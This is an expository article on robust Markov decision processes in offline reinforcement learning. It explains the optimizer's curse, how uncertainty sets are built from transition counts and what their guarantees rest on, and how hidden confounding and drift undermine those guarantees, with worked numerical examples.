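# Robust Markov decision processes with uncertainty sets built from data

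## Planning with a model estimated from data

A robust Markov decision process is a model for making a sequence of decisions when the planner does not know the probabilities exactly. The planner specifies a set of probabilities that could be the true ones and picks the course of action with the best worst-case result over that set. Operations researchers have studied the problem since the 1970s. It also arises in offline reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that looks for a good course of action using only existing records. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) lists education, healthcare and marketing as fields that use it because experiments can be too expensive or unethical.

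The obvious method in such cases is to estimate the probabilities from the records and plan as if the estimates were correct. Plans made this way tend to perform worse than predicted, even when the records are accurate and the estimates have no systematic error.

### The decision process

In each period of a Markov decision process (MDP), the process is in some state s and the planner takes an action a. The process then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s,a), and the planner collects a reward r(s,a,s′). The transition kernel P consists of these probabilities, with one distribution over next states for each state-action pair (s,a). The Markov assumption is that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

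A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. Since the path is random, planners compare policies by R(π,P), the expected value of this sum under policy π and kernel P.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes an example small enough to solve by hand. It has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action a leads to the good state with probability p(a) and otherwise to the bad one. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0. The process then returns to the start whatever the planner does, so only the choice at the start matters.

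To solve an MDP, let V(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can reach from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s,a) · ( r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ), with the sum running over next states s′.

In words, the value of a state is the largest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted expected value of the next state. The equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state. Such a policy needs no memory or randomisation. One way to find the solution is to start with any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

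In the example, V(good) = 1 + γV(start) and V(bad) = γV(start). If the planner takes an action with success probability p, then V(start) = γp/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, this is about 4.74p, so an action that succeeds half the time has a value of about 2.37.

### Counts and frequencies

Now suppose that nobody tells the planner the probabilities. There is a fixed dataset of transitions, each a record of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. The policy whose actions produced these records is the behaviour policy. Write n(s,a) for the number of times the dataset records the pair (s,a), and n(s,a,s′) for the number of those occasions on which s′ came next. The empirical model is the table of observed frequencies:

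P̂(s′ | s,a) = n(s,a,s′) / n(s,a).

This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the kernel under which the recorded transitions are most probable, as Nilim and El Ghaoui note in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. If the dataset never records a pair, the formula divides zero by zero, and the planner has to make some assumption about that pair's transitions.

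Planning on the empirical model replaces P with P̂ in the Bellman equation. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) described this as current practice and warned that the optimal policy can be quite sensitive to errors in the probabilities. The substitution also discards the count n(s,a), so 4 successes in 5 tries and 800 in 1,000 both enter the equation as 0.8.

### The optimizer's curse

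Suppose the start state has ten actions, each of which succeeds exactly half the time, and the dataset records each action five times. The probability that a given action succeeds four or five times is 6/32, or about 19%. The probability that none of the ten does so is (26/32)¹⁰, or about 12.5%. So with a probability of about 87%, the planner picks an action whose estimated success rate is at least 80%, even though its true rate is 50%.

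Averaged over all datasets of this size, the highest observed success rate of any action is 83%. The planner therefore predicts a return of about 3.93 but gets 2.37. Each of the ten estimates is unbiased, so if the planner had chosen an action before looking at the data, that action's observed success rate would have been right on average. The error arises because the planner uses the same noisy estimates both to choose the action and to predict how well it will do.

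Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, and its overestimate is that estimate minus its true value. Replacing its true value with that of the truly best option cannot increase the difference, since no option has a higher true value. Replacing its estimate with the best option's estimate cannot increase the difference either, since the chosen option has the highest estimate. The result is the estimation error of the truly best option, which averages zero when estimates are unbiased. The average overestimate of the chosen option therefore cannot be negative, and in any realistic case it is positive.

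The size of the disappointment depends on the noise and the number of options. In Smith and Winkler's calculation, with equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten. The observed frequency over five tries, each with a 50% chance of success, has a standard deviation of 0.22, so this calculation gives an average disappointment of about 0.34 in the ten-action case, close to the exact 0.33. With five hundred tries per action, it would fall to about 0.03.

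Disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, though the reduction is less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the paper's figure for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The average disappointment in that case is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first printed, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

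When the ten actions are equally good, the curse makes only the forecast wrong, but when some actions are better than others, it can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose an eleventh action succeeds 70% of the time and appears a thousand times in the dataset. Its observed success rate will be close to 0.7. In about 87% of datasets, one of the ten actions with less data will look better, and the planner will choose it and get a true return of 2.37 instead of 3.32.

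Sequential problems add a further source of error. The return is generally a nonlinear function of the kernel, so even an unbiased estimate of the kernel produces a biased estimate of the return, as Li and colleagues point out. For example, a machine might pay 1 in every period it runs and survive to the next with probability p. Its value is 1/(1 − γp), which is 1.82 for p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Estimating p from five observations and putting the estimate into the formula gives 2.26 on average. This overstates the value by 24%, even though there is no choice of action, because a lucky record raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. This effect is absent in the three-state example, where the value is proportional to p. When an MDP offers choices in many states, the Bellman equation also takes a maximum in each of them and passes any inflated value back to the states that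 lead there.

This can easily go unnoticed, even in published work. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two measured the improvement on an estimated model, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decision. The study also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above the level achieved by random placement. The standard evaluation still reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. The simulation does not prove those gains false, but it shows that the method can report gains of that size when no improvement is possible.

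One remedy is to split the records, using one half to choose an action and the other to estimate its value. In the ten-action case this would correct the forecast, since the second half would show 50% on average for whichever action the first half had favoured. Bastani and colleagues prove that splitting can fail with richer models. Statisticians usually pull the estimates of such models towards simpler patterns to avoid fitting noise, and the resulting bias can remain after the split. Even a perfect split would correct only the forecast, because the planner would still have chosen the lucky action.

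Refugee matching is a one-shot assignment, whereas an MDP describes a sequence of decisions in which each affects what follows. Wiesemann's lecture slides, *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, give a sequential example, the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. With accurate probabilities, the ordinary optimal policy kept the pole up for 32.67 seconds per run. With errors in the estimated probabilities, it kept the pole up for only 4.68 seconds. A robust policy facing estimation errors kept it up for 15.76 seconds, more than three times as long but less than half the time achieved with accurate probabilities. This is a single task, and one should not expect a gain of the same size on others.

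### The worst case over a set

The robust alternative keeps the empirical model but stops treating it as the truth. Around P̂ the planner places an uncertainty set U, a set of kernels that remain plausible given the data. The simplest version in Grand-Clément contains every kernel whose entries all lie within some distance ε of the observed frequencies, and ε can vary with the number of observations. The planner then solves

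maximise over policies π: the minimum over kernels P in U of R(π,P).

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy, its expected return under the worst kernel in U. The problem is often pictured as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an opponent, often called Nature, then picks the kernel in U that minimizes the policy's expected return. If the true kernel is in U, the policy's true expected return is at least its robust value. The game is a way to compute this lower bound and doesn't assume that the real environment is hostile.

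In the example with eleven actions, suppose the uncertainty set allows the true success probability to be up to 0.4 below the observed frequency for an action tried five times, but only 0.05 below for one tried a thousand times. (These widths are invented for illustration.) The worst-case success probability is then 0.4 for an action with four successes in five tries and 0.6 for one with five in five. The action tried a thousand times has an observed frequency of 0.7 and a worst case of 0.65, so the robust planner chooses it. Its robust value is 3.08, slightly below its true value of 3.32.

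Li and colleagues argue that, with a finite sample, a planner can reduce the optimism that comes from taking the maximum only by evaluating policies with a deliberate downward bias. Smith and Winkler recommended doing this with Bayesian estimates, which mix each observed value with a prior expectation. A prior worth twenty tries at 50% would turn four successes in five into 56% and leave the thousand-try action at almost 70%, so the Bayesian planner also chooses correctly here. But someone has to supply the prior, and Nilim and El Ghaoui considered the need for a full prior distribution over the transition matrix a serious obstacle in practice. Max-min planning is another way to introduce the bias. It needs no prior, but the planner has to decide how large the uncertainty set should be, and a careless choice can do just as much damage.

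The max-min formulation is older than the methods for building its set from data. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, gave policy-iteration algorithms for the worst and best cases, along with a Bayesian version of the problem. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the set by linear inequalities, which can express statistical confidence limits. Iyengar, whose 2002 report became a journal article in 2005, criticized Satia and Lave for not explaining how to construct the set. He identified rectangularity, the condition that the worst case can vary independently across state-action pairs, as what makes a robust Bellman equation valid. He also showed how to solve the problem with sets built from confidence regions, but acknowledged that Nilim and El Ghaoui had obtained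 those solution methods first, in a 2002 report. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, proved that the result is the same whether the planner or Nature moves first, and showed that sets defined by likelihood or entropy require almost no extra computation. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, used an observed history of the process to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability chosen in advance, so that the worst-case return over the region is guaranteed at that confidence level.

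## What an uncertainty set guarantees, and on what premises

The lower bound that a robust value provides depends on the true kernel being in the uncertainty set, which the planner cannot check because that kernel is unknown. A set built from data can at best contain it with a known probability, and even that depends on assumptions about where the data came from. Write P* for the true kernel, U for the uncertainty set and δ for a small probability such as 5%. The guarantee has three premises:

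1. Sampling: each recorded next state is a random draw from P* at the state and action recorded with it.
2. Specification: the planner's list of states is complete, each state includes everything that affects what happens next, and the rewards are correct.
3. Containment: with probability at least 1 − δ, the set U contains P* at all state-action pairs at once.

It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

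R(π,P*) ≥ min over P in U of R(π,P), for every policy π.

When P* is in U, the minimum over U cannot exceed the value under P*, which proves the bound. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) proves a version of this result that makes no assumptions about the behaviour policy. That policy affects which state-action pairs have many records, and therefore how large U has to be, but not whether the bound is valid.

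Requiring the sets to contain the true distributions at all state-action pairs at once is much stricter than requiring this at each pair separately. Suppose a problem has 100 pairs, and the set for each pair contains the true distribution in 95% of datasets. If the failures are independent, all 100 sets succeed together in only 0.6% of datasets. Petrik and Russell use the standard remedy, the union bound. The probability that at least one set fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, so if each of the 100 sets fails with probability at most δ/100, the chance of any failure is at most δ. Lowering the failure probability at each pair requires a larger set there.

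### Why the bound has to hold for every policy

A planner who fixes a policy before seeing the data needs a bound for that policy only. A robust planner picks the policy with the highest bound, and a bound can be high because of chance variation in the data.

The ten actions from before each have a true success rate of 50% and five recorded tries, and the worst case is again set 0.4 below the observed frequency. For any one action, this bound is wrong only if all five tries succeed, which puts the worst case at 0.6, above the true rate. That happens in one dataset out of 32, or about 3%. But in 27% of datasets, at least one of the ten actions succeeds on all five tries, and the planner then picks such an action. So the bound is 97% reliable for each action separately, but only 73% reliable for the action the planner chooses.

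Containment at all pairs removes this problem. When it holds for a dataset, every action's bound is correct, including the bound for the action that looked best. The planner can also compare policies by hand, change the rewards or the discount factor, and solve the problem again as often as necessary, because none of this affects whether P* is in U. But shrinking the set after seeing a disappointing result voids the guarantee.

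Planning on the empirical model offers no such protection at any sample size. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) gives a small MDP in which the forecast for the chosen policy is a safe bound with probability exactly 50% for any odd number of samples. For even numbers, the probability is 75% with two samples and decreases as the number grows.

Robust bounds tend to be too conservative. Petrik and Russell simulated 200 datasets at each sample size for a single transition with five possible outcomes, using sets designed to permit failures in 5% of cases. The bounds from confidence regions never failed. One reason is that the guarantee from such a set covers every policy, including those no planner would choose. Some later methods reduce this conservatism by using sets that need not contain the true kernel.

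### Symptoms that nobody recorded

Hospital records are a standard source of data for offline reinforcement learning, but they often violate the sampling premise. Doctors choose treatments based partly on things they see but do not record, such as how ill a patient looks. This causes hidden confounding, in which patients who received a treatment differ from those who did not, even when their recorded states are identical.

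Let u be the unrecorded condition and π_b the behaviour policy. A new policy that sees only the recorded state s faces the average kernel

P(s′ | s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a,u) · P(u | s), with the sum running over u.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, show that the records follow a different distribution, in which each term is multiplied by π_b(a | s,u) / π_b(a | s). This factor is above 1 for patients who were especially likely to be given the treatment by their doctors. If doctors ignored u, the factor would always be 1 and the records would be unbiased. Without a limit on the factor, the bias can be arbitrarily large.

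For an invented example, suppose that half of the patients in some recorded state are severely ill and half mildly ill, and that the doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The survival rates are:

| | Severe cases | Mild cases | In the records | If all patients got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 60% | 90% | 63% | 75% |
| No treatment | 40% | 80% | 76% | 60% |

Treatment helps both groups, but the records show the opposite because most of the treated patients were severely ill. A small dataset gives a wide uncertainty set around 76%, which may still include the true value of 60%. As records accumulate, the set shrinks toward 76% and almost certainly excludes the true value. The planner then withholds treatment and reports a false guarantee.

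Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that the policies they learned from real records were biased against aggressive intervention, because patients at greater risk of dying receive more treatment. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reviews an experiment with simulated sepsis patients, for whom a policy's true value can be computed. In it, Oberst and Sontag built a model from transition counts while hiding some state variables from the learner. The resulting policy's estimated value was far above the reward it earned in new simulations, and the estimates were closer to the truth when the learner saw the full state.

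*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two possible worlds, one with a hidden factor and one without, that produce exactly the same distribution of records but have different best actions. The paper calls the resulting uncertainty "delphic" and shows that it remains with infinite data.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou respond with a different kind of uncertainty set. They assume that knowing the hidden condition would change the odds of a doctor choosing a given action by at most a factor Λ in either direction, and derive the range of kernels consistent with the records. In the example, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1 overall and 9 to 1 for severe cases, so Λ is 9. The survival rate then lies between 35% and 79% with treatment and between 42% and 87% without it. Both ranges contain the true rate, so the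 robust bound is valid again, but the robust planner still withholds treatment because the worst-case survival rate is 42% without treatment and 35% with it.

Analysts also have to choose Λ, and they cannot use the records to test their choice. They often calibrate it against recorded variables. For example, if smoking has a Λ of 1.5, a researcher who doubts that any unrecorded variable has twice smoking's explanatory power might choose 3.

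This method also assumes that the hidden condition's next value may depend on the next recorded state but not on anything earlier. Severity often persists from one day to the next. In that case the recorded state leaves out something that affects the future, and the specification premise fails as well. The persistence is at least detectable, since Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that an analyst can test for the Markov property using recorded states and actions.

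### An environment that drifted

Under the sampling premise, all records come from a single true kernel. Suppose instead that an action succeeded 80% of the time during the first 500 recorded tries and 40% during the last 500, because a machine wore out. The pooled frequency is 60%. With the width of 0.05 used earlier for a thousand tries, the worst case is 55%, well above the 40% success rate from now on. The empirical model averages over the collection period, and more records from that period would only tighten the set around that average.

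Drift is easier to detect than hidden confounding if the records have dates, because an analyst can compare early and late frequencies. Discarding the old records then restores the sampling premise, but reduces n(s,a) and so widens the set. This works for a single abrupt change but is harder when the environment changes continuously, because no batch of records then comes from one kernel.

Ramani analyses a closely related case, in which all samples come from one distribution and the planner deploys the policy under another. The bound on the policy's loss relative to the best policy for the new environment has two parts. The statistical part depends on the radius and vanishes if the radius shrinks to zero as samples accumulate. The nonstatistical part is proportional to the distance between the two distributions and does not depend on the number of samples or the radius. The theorem assumes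 independent samples from a stable source, so it does not cover drift directly. But pooled records from a drifting environment behave much like samples from its average, and the gap between that average and the present environment produces an error of the same nonstatistical kind.

### States missing from the data

A state can be missing from the data in two ways. In the first, the planner knows that the state exists but has no record of it following a particular action. Suppose a treatment leads to a serious complication 1% of the time and the dataset has 50 records of the treatment. In about 60% of such datasets, the complication never follows the treatment, so the empirical model gives it a probability of zero.

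Whether the uncertainty set still allows for the complication depends on how the planner measures distance. Many sets use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. As Ramani defines it, the divergence from the empirical model is infinite for any distribution that gives an unrecorded outcome positive probability. A set that uses this divergence therefore excludes the true kernel in at least 60% of datasets, however large its finite radius. The chi-squared distance has the same problem, and Ramani notes that both satisfy the containment condition only in an approximate form. With total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, a set with a sufficiently large radius does allow for outcomes that the data never showed.

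Planners sometimes deliberately treat every unrecorded transition as impossible. Petrik and Russell did this in their experiments to make one method less conservative. The assumption can be reasonable when most transitions really are impossible, as when a swimmer can only move to an adjacent stretch of river, but it is an additional premise that the sampling argument does not support.

In the other case, the state is not on the planner's list, so no kernel in the set includes it, whatever the radius. Errors in the rewards are easier to bound. If the model overstates the reward by at most c in each period, the bound can be too high by up to c/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 an error of 0.1 per period can add up to 1.

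### A valid bound can be useless

Even when all the premises hold, a policy with a guarantee may still be poor. If r_min is the smallest possible reward, every policy earns at least r_min in each period, so its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). This bound always holds and requires no data. A planner who lets U contain every conceivable kernel gets a guarantee little better than this bound. In the three-state example, Nature would send every action to the bad state, and every policy would have a worst-case return of zero, which would give the planner no basis for choosing among them.

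The bound also applies only to the expected return. A policy whose expected return is well above its robust value can still do badly in a single run, which matters if the planner gets only one. The guarantee also does not limit how poorly the policy performs when the uncertainty set fails to contain the true model, which can happen for up to a fraction δ of datasets.

A guarantee that the robust policy is near-optimal requires an uncertainty set that contains the true kernel and is also small. Let π* be the optimal policy under the true kernel. The robust planner chooses a policy whose robust value is at least that of π*. If the set contains the true kernel, the chosen policy's true return is at least its robust value. Its loss compared with π* is therefore at most the difference between the true and robust values of π*. In the eleven-action example, this difference is 3.32 − 3.08 = 0.24,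 and the actual loss is zero.

Ramani proves that both the robust value and the true performance of the robust policy converge to the best possible value if the radius goes to zero as the amount of data grows. At a fixed sample size, a smaller radius gives a tighter bound on the loss but lowers the probability that the bound holds.

In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) suggest that decision makers who find the guaranteed value too low could collect more data or choose another method. Petrik and Russell add the option of keeping the policy already in use.

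### Random data or a random kernel

The probability 1 − δ can mean two things. In the frequentist reading, the true kernel P* is fixed and the dataset is random, so the uncertainty set computed from the dataset is random too. The set is a confidence region if it contains P* in at least a fraction 1 − δ of repeated datasets. In the Bayesian reading, the dataset is fixed and the planner treats the kernel as random, using the data to update a prior distribution over kernels. A set is a credible region if it holds at least 1 − δ of the resulting posterior probability.

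Suppose an action succeeded in all five of its recorded tries. The exact frequentist 95% lower limit on its success rate is 0.55, because with any lower rate, five successes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. Over repeated datasets, this method gives a limit no higher than the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it doesn't give a probability that the true rate exceeds 0.55 in this dataset. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior gives a lower limit of 0.61, and the true rate exceeds that limit with 95% probability, given these data and this prior.

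The frequentist and Bayesian readings also treat the choice of policy differently. In the frequentist reading, the chosen policy varies with the dataset, so the bound has to cover every policy. The Bayesian reading conditions on the dataset, which fixes the policy computed from it, so a probability statement about that policy is enough. Petrik and Russell use this to justify smaller uncertainty sets.

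The weak point of the Bayesian guarantee is the prior. If all ten actions succeed half the time, 27% of datasets contain an action with a perfect record, and the Bayesian limit of 0.61 for that action is too high. The 95% is correct as an average over success rates drawn from the prior, but under independent uniform priors, ten nearly equal success rates are very unlikely. A hierarchical prior, in which the records of one action or state inform the estimates for others, would lower the estimate for the action with the perfect record. Behzadian and colleagues consider such priors more practical when data are sparse.

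The Bayesian reading leads to an objective called the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, applied to MDPs. The planner looks for the policy π and the largest number y such that

Pr( R(π,P) ≥ y | data ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over kernels P from the posterior. With δ = 0.5 this maximises the median return, and with δ = 0 it maximises the worst case. Behzadian and colleagues describe a small positive value such as 0.05 as common practice. In finance, y is known as the value at risk.

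Finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, but robust MDPs give an approximation. If U is a credible region with probability 1 − δ, any policy's return exceeds its robust value with at least that probability. The robust value is therefore one of the numbers y that satisfy the criterion, though the largest such y may be much higher.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the gap with a single transition to one of three final states. Two states give a reward of 0.25 and the third gives −1. Their posterior mean probabilities are about 47.6%, 47.6% and 4.8%, so the mean return is 0.19. With δ = 0.2, the percentile value is 0.15 by exact calculation (Lobo and colleagues report 0.17), but the robust value over their credible region is only 0.025. The region has to be wide enough to cover uncertainty about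 which of the two equally good states will follow, even though this uncertainty has no effect on the return. The robust value is the worst case over the region, where all of that width goes toward making the bad state more likely.

### Estimation error and environmental change

Apart from those for hidden confounding, all the sets so far account for estimation error. Their radius reflects how far the empirical model may be from the kernel that produced the data, and it should shrink to zero as records accumulate. Much of the literature on robust reinforcement learning instead uses the same max-min formula to prepare for an environment that differs from the one where the data were recorded.

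*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* considers a drone whose flight conditions differ from the assumed distribution of wind and gusts. *DR-SAC* (2025) is motivated by the possibility that a policy will operate in a different environment from the one where its offline data were collected. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) uses a fixed "robustness budget" to limit how far the environment can depart from a reference model, which may be a simulator or a manufacturer's approximation.

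Ramani explicitly distinguishes the two problems. When the set represents estimation error, the planner wants the best policy for the true kernel and uses robustness to pursue it with limited data. In the fixed-radius problem, the planner wants the policy with the best worst case within a given distance of the recorded environment, and would still want it if that environment were known perfectly. Data there help to locate the centre of the set but give no reason to shrink it. Theorems about how many records a method needs are not comparable across the two problems, because the distance in each is to a different optimum.

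A planner may need protection against both estimation error and changes in the environment. If the estimation error is at most ε and the environment changes by at most ρ, a set of radius ε + ρ around the empirical model contains the new kernel, provided the distance obeys the triangle inequality, as total variation does. For an action with 700 successes in 1,000 tries, an estimation error of up to 0.05 and a possible change of up to 0.1 give a worst-case success probability of 0.55. With a million tries and the same frequency, the worst case would rise to about 0.6, and more data would barely raise it further because the environment could still change by 0.1.

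The value of ρ has to come from outside the dataset. Records from one hospital in one year contain no information about how much other hospitals differ from it, though data from several hospitals or years could suggest a plausible range for ρ.

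## Building the set from transition counts

Unlike the allowance for environmental change, the allowance for estimation error follows from the recorded counts. With S states and A actions, the standard construction has five steps:

1. Count the transitions n(s,a) and n(s,a,s′) for every state-action pair.
2. Compute the empirical model from them, and write p̂ for its distribution at a given pair.
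3. Choose a way to measure the distance between two distributions.
4. Divide the permitted failure probability δ among the S·A pairs, so that each gets δ/(SA).
5. Choose a radius for each pair so that the true distribution lies farther than this from p̂ with probability at most δ/(SA).

The uncertainty set contains every kernel whose distribution at each pair lies within that pair's radius. By the union bound, it contains the true kernel with probability at least 1 − δ. Step 4 splits δ equally by convention, but any shares that add up to δ would work.

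The most common distance is the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or twice the total variation distance. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, say it is popular because linear programming can find the worst case and the radius has a simple formula.

### The L1 radius

Let p be the true distribution at some pair and n the number of records there. Since p̂ and p both sum to 1, the total amount by which p̂ exceeds p in some states equals the total by which it falls short in the others. The L1 distance is therefore twice the excess:

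‖p̂ − p‖₁ = 2 · max over Q of ( p̂(Q) − p(Q) ), where Q ranges over all sets of next states.

The distance can reach r only if p̂(Q) exceeds p(Q) by at least r/2 for some Q. For any single Q, p̂(Q) is the fraction of n independent draws that landed in Q. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits the probability of such an excess to exp(−2n(r/2)²) = exp(−nr²/2). There are 2^S sets of next states, and two of them (the empty set and the set of all states) can never show an excess. Adding up the failure probabilities of the rest gives

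Pr( ‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ r ) ≤ (2^S − 2) · exp(−nr²/2).

Weissman and colleagues published this inequality in 2003, and the short proof comes from Petrik and Russell. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/(SA), solving for r and rounding 2^S − 2 up to 2^S gives the usual radius:

r(s,a) = √( (2/n(s,a)) · ln(S·A·2^S/δ) ).

The formula contains two union bounds. The factor S·A covers the state-action pairs, and 2^S covers the sets of next states.

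The original inequality is sharper for lopsided distributions. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates it with an exponent that depends on how evenly the next states can be split into two groups by their true probability. If one next state has a probability of 99%, the radius could be about 35% smaller. But the true distribution is unknown, so the planner has to use the exponent for an even split.

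### Two worked cases

Petrik and Russell give an example with three states and one action, in which ten transitions were recorded from the first state. Three led back to the first state, two to the second and five to the third. With δ = 0.1, S·A·2^S/δ is 240, and the radius is √(0.2 · ln 240) ≈ 1.05, just over half the maximum L1 distance of 2 between two distributions.

A radius of 1.05 lets Nature move up to 0.52 of the probability from some states to others, so the set includes a distribution that always leads to the third state and another that never does. In this example the true probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, exactly the observed frequencies, but the planner cannot know this. With 1,000 records in the same proportions, the radius falls to 0.10 and the third state's probability must lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

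With 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 78.3 and the radius is √(156.6/n). *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) notes that the L1 distance never exceeds 2. The radius is above 2 for any state-action pair with fewer than 40 records, so the set excludes no distribution there. Reducing the radius to 0.1 requires about 15,700 records per pair, or 6.3 million in all.

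The 2^S term contributes 69.3 of the 78.3, so the radius depends much more on the number of states than on the confidence level. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% widens the radius by only 2.5%. Doubling the number of states roughly doubles the records needed at each pair to keep the same radius. It also doubles the number of pairs, so the dataset has to be about four times as large.

This growth partly reflects a real increase in error. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* that the L1 deviation scales with √S. With 1,000 records and 100 equally likely next states, the average L1 error is about 0.25, not far below the radius of 0.40. If only four next states are possible, and equally likely, the average error is about 0.04, but the radius is still 0.40 because the formula uses the number of states on the planner's list rather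 than the number that can actually follow.

Planners can shrink the radius in several ways:

- **Known successors.** If the planner knows from outside the data that only k next states can follow, 2^k can replace 2^S. With k = 2, the L1 set is the same as the ordinary two-sided Hoeffding interval, as *What Are the Odds?* (2024) shows.
- **Known order of values.** Petrik and Russell show that if the planner knows in advance how the next states rank in value, as with stock levels in some inventory problems, about S sets of next states are enough instead of 2^S. In the 100-state case, the set would start to exclude distributions at 7 records instead of 40. The algorithm then has to keep its computed values in that order.
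- **Better bounds for small samples.** Mardia and colleagues derive a tighter L1 bound for pairs with fewer records than possible next states. In the 100-state case it starts to exclude distributions at 10 records, and at 40 records it gives a radius of 1.38 instead of 1.98. Above roughly 110 records, the Weissman radius is smaller than the one from their simplified formula.

The known-successors formula also applies to the earlier example with eleven actions, each of which can lead only to the good or the bad state. For 95% confidence across all eleven actions, the formula lets each success probability lie up to 0.78 from its observed frequency after five tries and up to 0.055 after a thousand. The widths invented for that example were 0.4 and 0.05, so the width for five tries was much too narrow.

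### Counts that depend on the outcomes

The Weissman inequality assumes that the count n is fixed in advance. In real records, n depends on the behaviour policy, which may react to earlier outcomes. If doctors abandon a drug after two early deaths, the short record they leave consists of bad outcomes. Small counts are then linked to unlucky results, and the inequality for a fixed n no longer applies directly. Petrik and Russell claim to need no assumption about the behaviour policy, but strictly, that claim requires a correction for this dependence.

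The simplest correction is another union bound. In a dataset of T records, n(s,a) can take at most T nonzero values, so dividing δ by T as well is enough. With a million records, this widens the radius in the 100-state case by about 8%. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) covers an unlimited number of time steps by allowing a failure probability proportional to 1/t² at step t, which keeps the total finite. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) uses a time-uniform version of the Weissman inequality, which holds at all sample sizes at once.

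### Other distances

The choice of distance determines which errors the set protects against. The table uses the earlier example of a treatment with 50 records and no recorded complication, here with recovery and the complication as the only possible outcomes. It shows the highest complication rate that each set allows at 95% confidence for this one state-action pair. In the formulas, p is a candidate distribution and the sums run over next states.

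| Distance | Formula | Can include unseen next states? | Highest complication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ abs(p − p̂) | Yes | 19% |
| Kullback–Leibler | Σ p · ln(p/p̂) | No | 0% |
| Reversed Kullback–Leibler (Burg) | Σ p̂ · ln(p̂/p) | Yes | 7.1% |
| Chi-squared, divided by p̂ | Σ (p − p̂)²/p̂ | No | 0% |
| Chi-squared, divided by p | Σ (p − p̂)²/p | Yes | 7.1% (large-sample approximation) |
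| Wasserstein | Least cost of moving probability from p̂ to p | Yes | Radius ÷ distance between the two outcomes |

The zeros reflect the problem with unrecorded outcomes described earlier, and no finite radius removes it. If the true complication rate is 1%, a dataset needs 299 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one complication.

Reversing the Kullback–Leibler divergence solves this problem. An unseen next state has p̂ = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so its probability q under p can be positive. The observed states then share the remaining 1 − q, which makes the divergence at least −ln(1 − q), so a radius ε allows q up to 1 − e^(−ε). Equivalently, the set allows a complication rate q as long as the probability of n records without a complication, (1 − q)ⁿ, is at least e^(−nε).

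For two outcomes, Mardia and colleagues bound the failure probability by 2e^(−nε), which gives the 7.1% in the table. The exact one-sided limit for 50 records without a complication is 5.8%. The total variation set allows a rate of up to 19% because Hoeffding's inequality gives the same radius at every observed frequency, even near zero, and that radius must be wide enough for rates near 50%, where the noise is greatest.

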